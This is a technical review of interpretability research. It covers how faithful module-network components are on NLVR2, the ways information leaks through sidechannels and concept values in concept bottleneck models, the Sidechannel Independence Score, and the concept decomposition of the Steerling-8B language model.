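The researchers scored the modules on the 536 annotated examples and counted a proposed box as matching a drawn one when their overlap exceeded 0.5. Some drawn boxes have no matching proposal, so even a perfect set of modules would score 0.89 F1.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | Faithfulness (F1) | `find` | `filter` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
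| LXMERT alone | 71.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Layer-count | 71.2 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sum-count | 68.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Graph-count | 69.6 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Graph-count, decontextualized | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained | 69.6 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count, both | 68.7 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

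Layer-count comes within half a point of LXMERT's accuracy, although its modules do almost nothing that their names suggest. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still returned the correct value, three. This is strong evidence that the answer does not come from the marked boxes. Replacing the probabilities in a trained network with a constant and measuring the change in accuracy would test this more directly, but Subramanian and colleagues report no such test.

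Replacing Layer-count with Graph-count raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Sum-count was as faithful as Graph-count but less accurate. Its high precision and low recall are consistent with its design, because marking several overlapping boxes makes its count too high. A network can avoid this by spreading a total probability of 1 across the boxes, but then none of them may exceed the 0.5 needed to count as marked.

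Decontextualization raised recall from 0.39 to 0.51 and lowered precision from 0.37 to 0.29, as the leakage explanation predicts, because `find` should stop filtering and mark more boxes. Decontextualization alone improved faithfulness by 0.05 and pre-training alone by 0.08, but together they improved it by 0.19. One plausible reason is that pre-training trains `find` to respond to the noun, and hiding the other words keeps later training from undoing this.

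The final network is 2.5 points less accurate than the Layer-count version, and its faithfulness is still only about half the ceiling. The two networks' faithfulness scores differ significantly (p < 0.001). But there is no Layer-count network with both fixes, so we don't know how much the fixes would help a network whose `count` can still do other modules' work. The accuracies are also reported without any measure of variation between training runs, so gaps of about a point may be noise.

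Some of the remaining unfaithfulness has little to do with shortcuts. The final network's `find` scores 0.71 on dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 on safety pins. `relocate`, which moves from one object to a related one such as a dog's tongue, stays at 0.21 even with both fixes. Its boxes cover only 7% of the image on average, compared with 19% for `find`, and small objects are harder to annotate and match.

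### How much the scoring rule matters

Layer-count has an F1 of only 0.11, although its precision and recall are both 0.39. The researchers calculated all three for each example and then averaged them, so the low F1 means that precision and recall were seldom high on the same example. They also tried three other rules, which gave rather different results.

| Network | Averaged by example | Pooled over all examples | Averaged by module use | Lenient precision |
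|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Layer-count | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Sum-count | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Graph-count | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Graph-count, decontextualized | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, pre-trained | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Graph-count, both | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

When the boxes from all examples are pooled, only about 7% of those that the Layer-count network marked were correct, compared with 34% for the final network. The lenient rule counts a marked box as a mistake only if it doesn't touch a correct one. This more than doubles Layer-count's score, so some of the boxes that had counted as mistakes were in roughly the right place.

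When scores are averaged by module use, the gap between the first network and the last shrinks from 0.36 to 0.16, and the gain from Graph-count alone shrinks to 0.04. This method counts each of the two images as a separate use. One image often contains nothing to mark, and a module that marks nothing there may get full credit, which would raise the score of even a module that has learned very little. Subramanian and colleagues don't explain how they scored such cases.

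The final network ranks first under every rule, and Layer-count ranks last or ties for last. I'd be wary of any claim about the size of the difference, because "four times as faithful" and "1.4 times as faithful" both describe the same two networks.

### Faithful networks did not generalize better

A network should handle new combinations of modules better if each module does its stated job. Training with module-output labels helped the text network in this way, but Subramanian and colleagues found no such benefit on images. They trained on programs of up to seven modules and tested on longer ones, then trained with at most one `filter` and tested with two or more. In another test, `filter` and `with-relation`, which checks how two objects relate, appeared together only in the test programs. The Layer-count network, which ranked last under all four scoring rules, tended to generalize best.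 The paper gives no figures for these tests.

One possible reason is that LXMERT's pretraining included many sentences like the ones that require new programs, such as those with two adjectives. Layer-count can use what the encoder learned from them. The faithful network may also not have been faithful enough to benefit, since a score of 0.47 means the next module still receives many wrong boxes.

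How finely a designer divides the work also matters. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) compared networks that use one component for all sub-tasks, one for each group of related sub-tasks (all the colours, for example), or a separate one for each sub-task. They trained the networks on digits with a limited set of combinations of shape, colour, size and brightness, and tested them on new combinations. Networks with a separate image encoder for each group did best, in some cases by about 15 percentage points. Ten times as much training data did not raise accuracy on the new combinations.

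They then gave separate encoders to an existing module network and tested it on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of computer-generated scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Accuracy on the new combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two objects had the same shape.

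These results don't contradict the ones on NLVR2. D'Amario and colleagues tested new combinations of visual properties, not longer programs, and they didn't check whether any module's output was right. Their separate encoders resemble decontextualization in that both limit how much unrelated information an encoder mixes into a module's input.

Better generalization is weak evidence that a module's name is accurate. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues (2022) built modules from Transformer layers and tested them on CLOSURE, which recombines familiar sub-tasks in new questions. With 12 modules that each handled a group of similar sub-tasks, accuracy was 93.7%. With randomly chosen groups it was 93.0%, but it fell to 68.4% when a step's position in the program, rather than its sub-task, determined which module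 ran. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on always using the same module for the same sub-task, but hardly at all on whether the sub-tasks sharing a module were similar.

These modules also pass complete image vectors to one another, so each has the kind of access that makes Layer-count a problem. Yamada and colleagues inspected the modules' attention maps and judged that the modules had learned their functions properly, but the researchers did not score the outputs.

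The tests themselves may not require a network to look at the right objects. To check whether a model does, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, count an answer as well grounded if it stays the same when the model sees only the relevant objects and changes when it sees only the irrelevant ones. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) applied this check to LXMERT on questions chosen to differ from its training data. LXMERT answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, but badly grounded answers accounted for 36.2 of those 53.5 percentage points.

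That figure probably overstates the problem, because a model can lose access to the relevant objects and still give the same answer to a yes-or-no question by chance. The check also tests the whole model, not each module, and Reich and Schultz did not apply it to NLVR2. Still, if LXMERT can pass such tests without relying on the right objects, a network built on it may gain little from a `find` module that marks them correctly.

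### Keeping other information away from a module

Later work has mostly confirmed that dividing a network into modules doesn't give those modules distinct jobs. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) reports, from about 20,000 trained models, that modular systems trained end to end specialize poorly, even though good specialization improves accuracy and training speed. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training method in which groups of neurons compete for inputs, and reports groups whose activity follows the class of the input, with little loss of accuracy. Following the input's class is a looser standard than doing a job that a designer named in advance.

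In *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when specialization succeeds. Their simplest example has eight objects, each with a size, a shape, a colour and a unique marker. Some outputs depend only on size, shape and colour. A network that learned those outputs from these three properties alone could get them right for all eight objects after seeing as few as three objects. But the markers also predict those outputs, and an undivided network always learns to use both the markers and the shared properties.

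Giving the shared outputs their own module didn't solve this if the module still received the markers. The module specialized only when it received just the shared properties. The proofs cover linear networks, which are much simpler than Visual-NMN, but separate processing streams also generalized better in an experiment with images of three-digit numbers.

Jarvis and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a module that should recognise red. If many of the red things in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to detect the logo instead. Graph-count withholds the image vectors from `count`, and decontextualization withholds the word "red" from `find[car]`. No similar restriction can withhold the colour itself from `find`, which needs the photograph to locate the car.

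## Concept models with a channel around the concepts

Concept bottleneck models, a design from 2020, also withhold information from one component. A neural network predicts concepts such as "gray hair" or "curved beak" from an image, and a separate predictor uses those concepts to predict the final label without access to the image. If that predictor is a linear layer, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, a person can see how much each concept contributed.

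People can also correct the concepts, which researchers call a concept intervention. If the model misses a bird's curved beak, a birdwatcher can switch that concept on, and the predictor calculates a new label.

Unlike module networks, which usually learn from answers alone, concept models usually train on concept labels too, so their concepts can be accurate even when the final prediction barely depends on them.

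### What missing concepts cost

A predictor that receives only concepts can't use information the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier that struggles to recognise reptiles because it lacks the concept "scales". A concept set C is incomplete if the image X still reduces uncertainty about the label Y once the concepts are known. In symbols, I(Y; X | C) > 0, where I is mutual information, which measures that reduction.

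In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured the drawback by deleting concepts from two datasets. They kept 22 of the 112 concepts that researchers normally use with CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species, and 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2, which contains 50 kinds of animal.

| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
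|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Hard concept bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Linear layer given the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

The hard concept bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept. The concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with a vector, which can also carry other information, and recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The opaque network doesn't use concepts, so its drop on CUB presumably comes from some difference in setup.

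The last row suggests that the bottleneck loses accuracy for different reasons on the two datasets. On AwA2, a linear layer reaches only 76.2% even when given the true values of the nine concepts, so the missing concepts limit accuracy. On CUB, the 22 true concepts would be enough for 84.9%, far more than any of the models achieves. Much of the bottleneck's loss there must come from mistakes in predicting the concepts. Extra information from the image can compensate for these mistakes as well as for missing concepts.

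The 100% for CUB also comes from how researchers label the dataset. They assign concepts by majority vote over all the photographs of a species, so those photographs all get the same concepts, and each species gets its own combination. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, instead used the concepts an annotator had marked in each photograph. Their best classifier identified the species from these only 37.5% of the time. The annotations contain errors, so this isn't a strict upper limit, but published accuracies for concept models exceed 70%.

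The usual remedy is a sidechannel from the image to the final predictor, which handles what the readable parts can't express, as `extract-answer` does in the text network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Steerling-8B, a language model, likewise kept an unexplained residual because removing it harmed the model's capabilities.

### Readable functions and readable inputs

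Many sidechannel designs exist, but Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that they share one structure. A concept predictor maps the image x to concepts c, a sidechannel predictor maps x to some other value z, and a task predictor maps c and z to the label y. The probability of a label is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

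where the sum runs over all possible values of c and z. In models that produce a single value for each, the sum reduces to one evaluation of the task predictor.

In the Concept Residual Model (CRM), z is a vector, and the task predictor is a neural network that receives both the concepts and z. In the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR), the task predictor is a set of learned logic rules, and z is the choice of which one to apply to the concepts.

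CMR looks much easier to understand than CRM because its last step is a rule, while CRM's is a neural network. Debot and Marra use the term functional interpretability when a person can read the function that turns the inputs into the label. They distinguish it from representation interpretability, which requires the inputs themselves to be readable. A linear layer is a readable function, but if one of its inputs is a sidechannel value that already encodes the answer, reading the layer reveals only that the answer came from the sidechannel. A neural network that uses only concepts has readable inputs, even though nobody can follow how it combines them.

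CMR can have a readable function and still get its answer from the sidechannel. Suppose two of its rules are "young if gray hair" and "young if not gray hair". For any face, one of these rules gives "young" and the other gives "not young". The sidechannel can therefore produce either answer by choosing the rule, whatever the concept predictor predicts about the hair. A user would see a correct concept and a simple rule, but the reason for choosing that rule would be hidden in a neural network.

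### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on its sidechannel by comparing two ways of running it. In default mode, the model runs as usual. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the image, so the image can affect the label only through the concepts. One way to make z independent of the image is to replace it with its average over the training set.

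The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same prediction:

SIS = (1/n) Σ 1[default prediction = bottleneck prediction]

The bracket equals 1 when the predictions match and 0 otherwise. The paper describes the score as how often the prediction changes, but the formula measures how often it stays the same, so a high score means little dependence on the sidechannel.

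Debot and Marra also give an example of the score's margin of error that is too narrow. They measure 60% on 1,000 test cases and state a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. The formula they cite, Hoeffding's inequality, bounds the probability of an error of at least ε by 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting that to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.043

The interval is therefore about 55.7% to 64.3%. A margin of two points would take about 4,600 cases.

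It is easy to read too much into the score, because the two modes can agree by chance. Suppose a model calls 80% of faces young in default mode and every face young in bottleneck mode. Its score is 80%, although the concepts have no effect on its bottleneck predictions. Interpreting the score therefore requires a baseline, such as the agreement produced by always predicting the same class.

The replacement value matters too. A neural task predictor may never have received anything like the average vector in training, so its predictions could change partly because the input is unfamiliar. Debot and Marra used the average for CRM and similar models trained without a penalty on sidechannel use. When they added the penalty, they trained the replacement value along with the rest of the model, so comparing results with and without the penalty may overstate how much it helped.

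### A penalty for using the sidechannel

The penalty makes agreement between the two modes part of the training objective. Training maximizes the following, summed over the training examples:

log p(y|c,x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · D

The first term rewards correct labels and the α term rewards correct concepts. The divergence D measures how far apart the label probabilities are in default and bottleneck mode, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance.

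For a yes-or-no label, one suitable divergence D is the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in bottleneck mode and could raise it to 0.9 in default mode by using the sidechannel. The first term would improve by log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, and D would rise from 0 to 0.3. With β = 1 the penalty is 0.3, so using the sidechannel still improves the objective. With β = 2 the penalty is 0.6, so training favors leaving both probabilities at 0.6.

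Debot and Marra tried penalty weights from 0.0001 to 5 and let the user choose one based on how much accuracy to give up. The penalty works with any of the designs because it depends only on the predictions from the two modes.

### When the concepts suffice but the predictor doesn't

A model may need its sidechannel even if its concepts contain everything relevant to the label. In Debot and Marra's example, the label is the exclusive-or of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and the task predictor is a linear layer, which cannot compute exclusive-or from c₁ and c₂ alone. The concepts here are correct, unlike the swapped digits of a reasoning shortcut.

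A linear layer calculates w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. To output 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), it needs w₂ + b and w₁ + b to be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. To output 0 for (0,0) and (1,1), it needs b and w₁ + w₂ + b to be zero or negative, so the same sum must be zero or negative. No choice of w₁, w₂ and b satisfies both requirements.

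The sidechannel can solve this by supplying combinations of the concepts.

| c₁ | c₂ | z₁ = c₁ and not c₂ | z₂ = c₂ and not c₁ | z₁ + z₂ | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linear layer now only has to add z₁ and z₂. If it puts no weight on the concepts, it gives the same answer in all four cases when the sidechannel is fixed. If the cases are equally common, the SIS is 50%, even though the model depends entirely on its sidechannel.

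A sidechannel that carries only the logical AND of c₁ and c₂ would give a better score. The layer can then add the two concepts and subtract twice the sidechannel's value. Fixing the sidechannel at 0 changes the answer only for (1,1), so the score is 75%. No perfectly accurate linear model can score higher, because a linear layer gets at most three of the four cases right from the concepts alone.

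So a readable but limited task predictor can make a model depend more on unreadable inputs. A neural network in its place could calculate the exclusive-or from the concepts without using the sidechannel, but then nobody could read the final step.

### Faces and handwritten digits

Debot and Marra tested these ideas on two datasets. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for facial attributes. They chose "Male", "Young" and "Attractive" as the labels to predict and used the other attributes as concepts, but these concepts don't contain enough information to determine the labels. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The concepts are the two digits, which are enough to determine the label.

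The models were CRM, CMR, CEM, a linear version of CRM, and the Deep Concept Reasoner, whose sidechannel generates a new logic rule for each input. When trained only for accuracy, they relied heavily on their sidechannels. Even CRM and CEM did so on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are sufficient and the task predictor is a neural network that could have added the digits on its own. With the penalty, these two models reached high accuracy without relying on the sidechannel, so their earlier dependence came from training and wasn't required by the task.

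On MNIST-Addition, the linear model and the Deep Concept Reasoner could be accurate only by depending completely on the sidechannel, and were very inaccurate when independent of it. The addition task contains the exclusive-or problem, since if the only digits are 0 and 9, the sum is 9 exactly when the digits differ.

For the linear model, part of this trade-off arises because it makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each possible sum. If it instead chose the sum with the highest score, it could add digits a and b from the concepts alone by giving each possible sum s a score of 2s(a + b) − s². This score is linear in the concepts and highest at s = a + b. Changing the output might therefore have avoided the need for a sidechannel without making the predictor less readable.

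CMR should have been able to add the digits in bottleneck mode, where it applies all its rules and returns true if any of them does. A sum of 9 needs ten rules, one for each pair of digits that adds up to 9. In practice, CMR failed to learn suitable rules. Debot and Marra then took rules from decision trees trained on the correct concepts and inserted them into CMR, which brought both its accuracy and its SIS close to 100%.

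On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, and the most accurate one trained without it reached 84.94%. In the unpenalized model, many of the largest weights for predicting "Young" were on unnamed sidechannel values. In the penalized model, large weights were on concepts such as "Gray Hair", and the total weight on the sidechannel was much smaller. This suggests that most of the unpenalized model's sidechannel use added almost no accuracy.

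Weights alone are weak evidence of how much a model relies on its sidechannel, because a model can halve the weight on a sidechannel value and double the value without changing any prediction. The concepts can't be rescaled this way because they are always 0 or 1. The SIS doesn't have this weakness, and the intervention tests support the same conclusion, since correcting concepts improved accuracy more in models trained with the penalty.

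### Other ways to make a model use its concepts

Dropout switches off the whole sidechannel for randomly chosen batches of training examples. The task predictor must learn to predict without it on those batches, but can still use it freely on the rest. In Debot and Marra's comparison on CelebA, dropout improved CRM's score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy.

Detaching splits the prediction into f(c) + g(z) and trains f to predict the label from the concepts c alone. This makes f as useful as possible, but g can still outweigh it in the sum. In the same comparison, detaching improved the score only slightly.

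Disentanglement is meant to keep the sidechannel from repeating information that the concepts already carry. Any other information about the label can still pass through, so a disentangled model can still depend on its sidechannel. Disentanglement can also harm a model unnecessarily. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, a disentangled sidechannel in CMR has no relevant information left for choosing a rule, so the choice becomes effectively random.

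Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a completeness score, which Debot and Marra give as

τ = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The ratio τ is the information the concepts contain about the label, divided by the information the concepts and the image together contain about it. It measures whether the concepts could support the prediction, not whether the model uses them. In the exclusive-or example, the concepts determine the label, so τ is 1 even for the model that puts no weight on them.

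### Information hidden in the concept values

All these remedies treat the concepts as the readable part of the model. But concept values can carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call leakage. Leakage is worst with soft concepts, which are probabilities. A label predictor can treat 0.85 and 0.95 differently even though both mean "probably yes".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that predicted concept probabilities can carry information that the true concept labels lack. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", which were false for every remaining image. They then froze that network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. True concept labels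 would have allowed 50% accuracy, but the probabilities gave 69% because they reflected how much each image resembled a 4 or a 5, which helps identify the digit.

Training all the parts together produced a more extreme result in another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. They generated three independent quantities and asked whether at least two were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the three. A network given those two concepts' true values reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The concept model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the missing quantity with an AUC of about 0.75.

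Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled value that could have carried the missing quantity. It didn't do so consistently, and information still leaked into the named concepts. Adding such a sidechannel therefore doesn't always prevent leakage.

The model with two concepts had no sidechannel, so its default and bottleneck modes would be identical and its SIS would be 100%. Yet its near-perfect accuracy depended on information hidden in the concept values. A high SIS therefore rules out the sidechannel as a source of hidden information, but not the concept values.

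The SIS penalty could make leakage worse because it penalizes information in z but not in c. If training can adjust soft concept values to reduce label prediction errors, it could lower both those errors and the penalty by moving information from the sidechannel into the concepts.

Debot and Marra largely block this route in their experiments by rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on and by not letting the label error adjust the concept predictor through the concepts. The label error can still affect the concepts indirectly, because CEM predicts its concepts from the same vectors it uses as its sidechannel, and on MNIST-Addition the concept predictor and sidechannel share a trainable encoder. Debot and Marra don't measure whether the penalty changes what the concept values encode. A direct check would be to train models with increasing values of β and test how well a separate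 classifier predicts the label from their concepts alone, compared with the true concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues' results show why such a check would be worthwhile. In their model, a separate classifier predicted species from concept scores alone. Training the concept scores on the species label as well raised the classifier's accuracy from 43% to 55%, but lowered the scores' accuracy on the properties they were named for from 90.4% to 70.6%.

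Rounding doesn't always help either. Because CUB's usual labels give each species its own combination of concepts, a network can recognise the species and then output the usual concepts for that species. The rounded concepts then still identify the species. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' models, a classifier identified 72.1% of birds from the unrounded concept scores and 72.6% from the rounded ones. When the researchers restricted each score to information from a 33-by-33-pixel patch, accuracy on the unrounded scores fell to 42.8%.

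Even those local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. The model used the distinctive head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. Training on annotations of individual photographs reduced this bias. In CEM, blurring the part that a concept describes lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Most of the blurring's effect on the prediction bypassed the concept score that a user would inspect.

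A model can pass a leakage test by ignoring its concepts, whereas it can pass the SIS test by overloading them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tests for leakage by comparing how much information predicted concepts carry about the label with how much the true concepts carry. On one training run, the predicted concepts had an excess of 0.0523 in an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0982 in CEM. An energy-based concept model scored only 0.0017 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

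Some researchers try to compress the concept values instead. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that concepts retain about the image while preserving what they carry about the label. It reports less leakage and higher accuracy on three datasets, and that leakage harms the use of concepts much more than their detection. This fits the cases above, where the model detects concepts accurately but its prediction depends on something else.

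### Is leakage harmful?

Most of this literature treats leakage as a defect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct, and that CEM may be less interpretable than the ordinary bottleneck it was meant to improve on.

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees. He argues that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can list and label every relevant property in advance. An accurate model must therefore get some information from outside the concepts. He also counts information in a sidechannel as leakage, so on his view the choice is between some leakage and a model too inaccurate to use.

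He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means the extra information covers what the concepts leave out. Localization means the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that an intervention changes. If the sidechannel has its own copy of "curved beak", for example, correcting the concept doesn't change the copy, and the model may still give its old answer.

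To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that replaces every predicted concept with its true value and penalizes the model if it still gets the label wrong. This directly encourages sufficiency, but its effect on localization is less certain. He hypothesizes that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the correct concepts they receive is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

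His main experiment uses CUB with 22 concepts and a sidechannel of 500 values. With the extra training term, the model reached 73.31% accuracy, against 47.61% for a concept bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. It predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the bottleneck (an AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%), and its classification accuracy rose when he corrected them. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, close to the 4.45 that matched between two bottlenecks trained from different random starts. When the sidechannel model was trained without the extra term, only 2.01 matched.

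Marcou and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, found a similar benefit in a model that also updates the sidechannel after a correction. It learns how concepts and sidechannel values vary together. For one concept and one sidechannel value, the update is

new z = old z + (covariance of z and c / variance of c) × change in c

On CUB with 22 concepts and a sidechannel of 500 values, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy unless training included the extra term. With the term, correcting more concepts raised accuracy strongly. Updating the sidechannel was not enough by itself.

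These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but they are weaker evidence of how well people could correct such a model in practice. The corrections use CUB's species-wide labels, which agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A correction may therefore supply a typical feature of the species that isn't visible in the photograph, and a person looking at the photograph couldn't always provide it.

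A list of the top five weights also can't show how much the sidechannel contributes in total, because hundreds of small weights could add up to more than five large ones. Fixing the 500 sidechannel values and calculating the SIS would show how many predictions depend on them. A model can respond well to corrections and still have a low SIS, because corrections test only whether the concepts affect its predictions, which can also depend on the sidechannel.

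Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The second claim confuses explaining why a label is correct with explaining why the model predicted it. A bottleneck without leakage may have too few concepts to explain why a bird belongs to a species, but a person can still trace the model's prediction, right or wrong, to the concepts that produced it. With a sidechannel, part of that trace is missing, and the visible concepts don't indicate how large the missing part is.

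He accepts that leakage may make corrections less reliable when new data differ from the training data. He also accepts that it may let a model exploit accidental patterns, but he considers this a general problem of neural networks. For a radiologist who wants an accurate prediction and a way to add a finding, his model has clear advantages over one that loses 26 points of accuracy. Those advantages matter less to someone checking whether a diagnosis depends on the listed findings or on, say, a mark left by a particular scanner, because the sidechannel could carry that mark without changing any concept.

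## A language model that keeps an unexplained residual

The bird classifiers had at most 112 concepts, but a language model has to predict text about anything. Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, uses more than 33,000 named concepts and still keeps a sidechannel for information those concepts don't capture. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and published its technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. All the results below are Guide Labs' own, except for one outside test.

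Steerling-8B learns by predicting hidden tokens (words or parts of words) in a text. An automated annotator labelled short passages of the training text with "known" concepts, which range from broad topics such as politics to styles such as a formal tone. The model also has about 100,000 "unknown" concepts, which it forms without labels and which have no names.

### Why the sum is always exact

For each token, the main body of the network, a transformer, produces a vector h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its output layer, which takes the dot product of h and a weight vector W for each possible token. The result is that token's logit, a score; the higher it is, the more probable the token.

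Steerling-8B has a concept module between the transformer and the output layer. Small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector. Multiplying these vectors by their activations and adding them up gives k for the known concepts and u for the unknown ones. The residual is whatever remains:

ε = h − k − u

The output layer receives k + u + ε, so every logit splits into three parts:

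logit = k·W + u·W + ε·W

This split is exact, but substituting the definition of ε into the sum just gives back h. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) diagrams this as removing the concept information and then adding it back. Unless someone edits the concepts, the finished model's output layer receives the same vector as it would without the concept module.

Suppose a token's logit is 10, with 6 from the known concepts, 3 from the unknown ones and 1 from the residual. If the concept networks broke and the known and unknown concepts contributed only 0.5 each, the residual would contribute 9 and the logit would still be 10. The three parts would add up to the logit just as exactly if the concept vectors were random. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* warns that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

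### How training moves predictions into the concepts

The most direct way to discourage the model from relying on the residual is dropout, which randomly removes parts of the residual during training so that the concepts have to supply the missing information. The dropout rate was 10% in the main training run and 30% in mid-training, a shorter run that followed.

Training also adds three losses to the usual one for predicting tokens. The concept loss compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. A label records that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which word, so training calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once:

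1 − Π(1 − activation at each hidden token)

For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 give 0.75. This loss teaches the model to detect concepts, whether or not it uses them for prediction.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for what the known part leaves out of h, by penalizing the squared distance between u and h − k*. Here k* is the known part calculated from the labels. If both parts were perfect, the residual would be zero. But this loss adjusts only the network that produces the unknown concepts, so it shrinks the residual by moving its contents into unnamed concepts.

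The independence loss penalizes covariance between k and u to reduce how much the unknown concepts duplicate information in the known ones. None of the three losses directly rewards the model for predicting from known concepts rather than unknown ones.

To guard against leakage, the developers also replaced the predicted known part with k* early in training, so that errors in token prediction couldn't push extra information into the activations. They gradually reduced this substitution and ended it during mid-training, because labels aren't available when the model is in use.

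### What the four metrics measure

The paper evaluates the concept module with four metrics, three of which closely follow the training losses.

Concept loss is the same loss on text held out from training. The score of 0.002 is weak evidence of accurate detection, because nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage. If a passage typically had ten of them, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,000 would score about 0.003. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives better evidence by reporting a detection AUC of 96.2%.

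Concept independence loss, also computed on held-out text, measures how strongly k and u vary together. It detects only linear relationships. It also depends on the size of the vectors, so halving every known vector would cut the loss to a quarter. A low value could therefore also mean that the known concepts contribute little.

Known concept alignment evaluates the concept vectors themselves. For a sample of concepts, the developers found the tokens whose logits each vector raises most. Another language model then rated how well those tokens fit the concept's name and description, on a scale from 1 to 5. A concept can score 5 even if it rarely affects predictions.

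Concept contribution is meant to measure how much of a prediction comes from the concept module:

(|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |ε·W|)

The developers average this over predictions on held-out text. The score counts the unknown concepts in full. If the known concepts contribute 8 to a logit, the unknown ones 0.5 and the residual 1.5, the score is 85%. Swapping the known and unknown contributions leaves the score at 85%, but then only 5% of the total has a human-readable name.

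| Metric | After main training | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
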